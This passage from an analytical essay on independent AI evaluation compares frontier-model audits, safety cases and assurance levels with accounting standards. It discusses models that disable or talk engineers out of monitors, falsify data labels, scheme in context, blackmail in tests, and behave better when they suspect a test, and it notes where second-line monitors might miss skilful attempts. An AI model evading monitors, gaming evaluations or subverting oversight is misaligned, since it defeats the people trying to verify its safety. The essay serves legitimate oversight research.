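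Agreed procedures also work badly when something unexpected happens. If the model persuaded an engineer to switch off the monitor, none of the listed commands would appear in the model's log. The evaluator could agree on extra procedures with the client or describe its concerns in a separate document. The IAASB allows both, but requires practitioners to distinguish the findings clearly from any other work.

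### Testing the developer's claims

An evaluator can instead take a safety claim and try to prove it wrong. In late September 2026 Apollo Research proposed that embedded evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and report the results publicly. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out claims about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control it or its successors. In Apollo's view, developers can safely continue only if they can confidently claim that:

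- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion
- strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no propensity for it
- the model never attempted subversion while working inside the company
- the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred

Apollo's team at OpenAI is examining the same four areas, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

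In Apollo's words, the claim about work inside the company is "Subversion was never attempted during internal deployment." A single counterexample would refute it, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose the evaluator in the example accepts the story about the frozen computer, so it has found no attempts in *n* = 3,000 sessions. The highest rate of attempts *p* that is still consistent with this, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

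(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

so *p* is about 3/*n*, or 0.1%. As many as 500 of October's sessions could therefore have contained an attempt. If 50 of them did, a sample of 3,000 would miss every one about 74% of the time. The evaluator would need to check about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Software could search all 500,000, but it would find only the attempts it could recognise. So the developer's claim that the model never attempted subversion depends partly on the developer's other claim, that it would detect subversive reasoning.

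The evaluator must also decide whether to accept the developer's explanation. If the model could have fixed the computer without touching the monitor, one evaluator might call the session subversion and another carelessness. Apollo's claim doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what counts as an attempt.

Claims about training need different evidence, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model has little chance of establishing what its training rewarded. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out or check "training-run assessments", which can cover earlier versions of the model, its training environments, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

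In claim testing, the evaluator judges whether the claims are true, but whoever writes them decides what needs to be true. Developers have a reason to write modest claims, since "We know of no successful subversion in our logs" is far easier to defend than Apollo's version. But if developers adopt Apollo's list and Apollo tests them against it, the evaluator is again supplying the criteria, as written claims instead of scores. That creates a self-review threat, because Apollo would have to notice if one of its own claims was badly worded or irrelevant.

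The four claims also may not be enough. Apollo Research describes them as claims that "every safety case must make", but all four could be true of a model that would readily help a criminal build a weapon, since the model could do so without subverting its developer. Someone with responsibility to the public would have to decide what else to require and how strong the "strong evaluations" have to be.

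### Attacking a safety argument

A safety case joins such claims into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer supports that main claim with narrower claims, and those with evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer could argue that scheming was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

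The developer in the example might argue from its controls. The model switched off the monitor in 0.4% of test runs. If it did so equally often at work, October's sessions would include 2,000 attempts. The developer says that a second monitoring system catches 99% of them, which leaves

500,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 20

undetected attempts a month, and it argues that 20 attempts are too few to do serious damage.

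A reviewer can challenge each step in this argument. It assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. If the model behaved well in the 380 runs only because it suspected a test, and all four attempts came from the other 620, the true rate is about 0.65% and the number of undetected attempts rises to 32. Even that may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The argument also relies on the 99% figure, which the developer may have measured on clumsy attempts. If the second system catches only 90% of skilful ones, the number of undetected attempts rises to 200. This gives the reviewer a reason to examine the second monitoring system most closely, which a bare list of findings would not have done.

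In a September 2026 assessment, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra over three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo thus warned readers not to rely on a figure that would otherwise have looked excellent, without issuing a pass or a fail.

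Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well. If that is still true, an honest safety case will have visible gaps, and someone will have to decide which are serious enough to justify rejecting it.

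In a safety case, the developer chooses the argument and the reviewer judges its steps. Whoever accepts the case decides whether the remaining risk, such as 20 undetected attempts a month, is tolerable. Without a regulator, the developer usually makes that decision, and the reviewer's objections are only advice. The developer also wants the case to succeed, much like a client making a tax argument before a tribunal. A reviewer who helped construct the case faces an advocacy threat as well as a self-review threat. Even an uninvolved reviewer may concentrate on the steps the developer wrote down and overlook a danger the developer left out.

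### Grading the auditor's confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit's conclusions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Largely the company's statements, plus the auditor's own tests of the model | Deliberate concealment; abilities that need sophisticated testing to reveal |
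| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mainly direct evidence, including repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring, with all the company's activities presumed in scope | Extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware itself, and several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

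Brundage and colleagues guessed that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

A high AAL doesn't mean that a system is safe. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous, while an AAL-1 audit could find nothing wrong because the auditor had three weeks and believed what the company said. The invented evaluation is at AAL-1, since the developer supplied the logs. If the evaluator came back for six months and collected the logs itself, it might discover 40 suspicious sessions that the developer had left out, and the AAL would rise even though the findings were worse. A customer who chose between two developers by comparing their AALs could easily choose the one with the more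 dangerous system.

The conclusions still need criteria. In one of the paper's AAL-1 examples, the auditor finds no evidence that a system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2 the auditor confirms that the company followed its release gate, and at AAL-3 that it hid no training runs above an "agreed threshold". Someone has to define "reliably", write the release gate and agree on the threshold. AAL-1 shares the name "limited assurance" with accountants' lower level of assurance, but accountants can't give even that level without suitable criteria, and AAL-1 has no such requirement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

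The levels shift the judgement of how far to trust the work from readers to the auditor. This helps because few readers could tell from a list of interviews and documents whether three weeks had been enough. But an auditor who assigns the level is grading its own work, and has a reason to describe a thin AAL-2 audit as a solid one. Audits that last for years also create a familiarity threat. Brundage and colleagues respond by tightening the independence rules as the level rises. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit.

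### Will readers treat any report as approval?

Accountants use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors undertake to do. An investor may take a clean opinion to mean that a company is well run or free of fraud, when the auditor has said only that its accounts follow the reporting framework in all material respects. If readers misunderstand audit opinions, which are familiar and use standard wording, they will probably misunderstand an unfamiliar AI evaluation report too.

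The worry about reports without a pass mark is that the public will mistake a developer's announcement of an outside review for approval. Findings alone may be especially easy to misread, because most people don't know whether a rate of 4 in 1,000 is high. If the developer releases the model a few days after the report, many will also assume that the evaluator agreed to the release.

People already read too much into AI test results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes companies that test their models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning", often citing GPQA, a respected science benchmark. This is only indirect evidence, since it concerns companies' claims about their models' abilities, not outsiders' safety reports. But safety claims can be stretched in the same way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that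 when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built, though a customer could reasonably have thought it meant more.

Readers can also take a report as a condemnation. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo was still unsure whether that advice had been adequate or overly cautious. The released version schemed half as often in one setting but showed no significant change in another. Apollo plans to make more targeted recommendations so that developers and the public are less likely to misunderstand them.

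Evaluators can't prevent every misreading. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the view of Evan Hubinger, who worked on an Anthropic study of blackmail by AI models. He argued that the researchers had made it very clear they were stress-testing the models, and don't necessarily deserve the blame for misinterpretations. That is fair, but their explanation doesn't reach people who see only the headline.

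To limit misunderstanding, the IAASB requires practitioners to state in an agreed-upon procedures report that the work is not assurance, that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. A practitioner who adds a summary must warn that it is no substitute for the full report. These statements help people who read the report, but a developer can leave them out of its press release. An evaluator could require by contract that the developer quote the findings only together with their main limits.

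Another remedy is for several evaluators to publish their disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to encourage this as well as allow it. A developer would find it hard to announce that outside experts had approved its model if two of their reports contradicted each other. In the example, if two evaluators classified the frozen-computer session differently, readers would learn that the answer depends on what counts as an attempt.

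How often readers would see a disagreement depends on how differently the evaluators think. Suppose three evaluators each use a different measure from the earlier toy example, with its 30% chance of a pass on each. If the results are independent, the chance that the evaluators don't all agree is

1 − 0.3³ − 0.7³ = 0.63

If the correlation between measures is 0.8, as it might be for evaluators who share assumptions, the chance falls to about 13%.

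Published disagreements also have to be specific, or a developer can say that experts differ and cite whichever report it prefers. Evaluators could write a joint note explaining whether they disagree about the facts, the choice of test or how much risk is acceptable. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate their concerns. The joint notes could appear in those reports, and the most serious disagreements could go to people who can act on them.

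Accountants publish some of their own disagreements. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions ISRS 4400 (Revised)* records that one board member voted against the revised standard on agreed-upon procedures, and the public minutes give that member's reasons. The board's vote still settled which standard practitioners should follow. Evaluators who disagree about a model have no such vote, so the developer usually decides what happens next.
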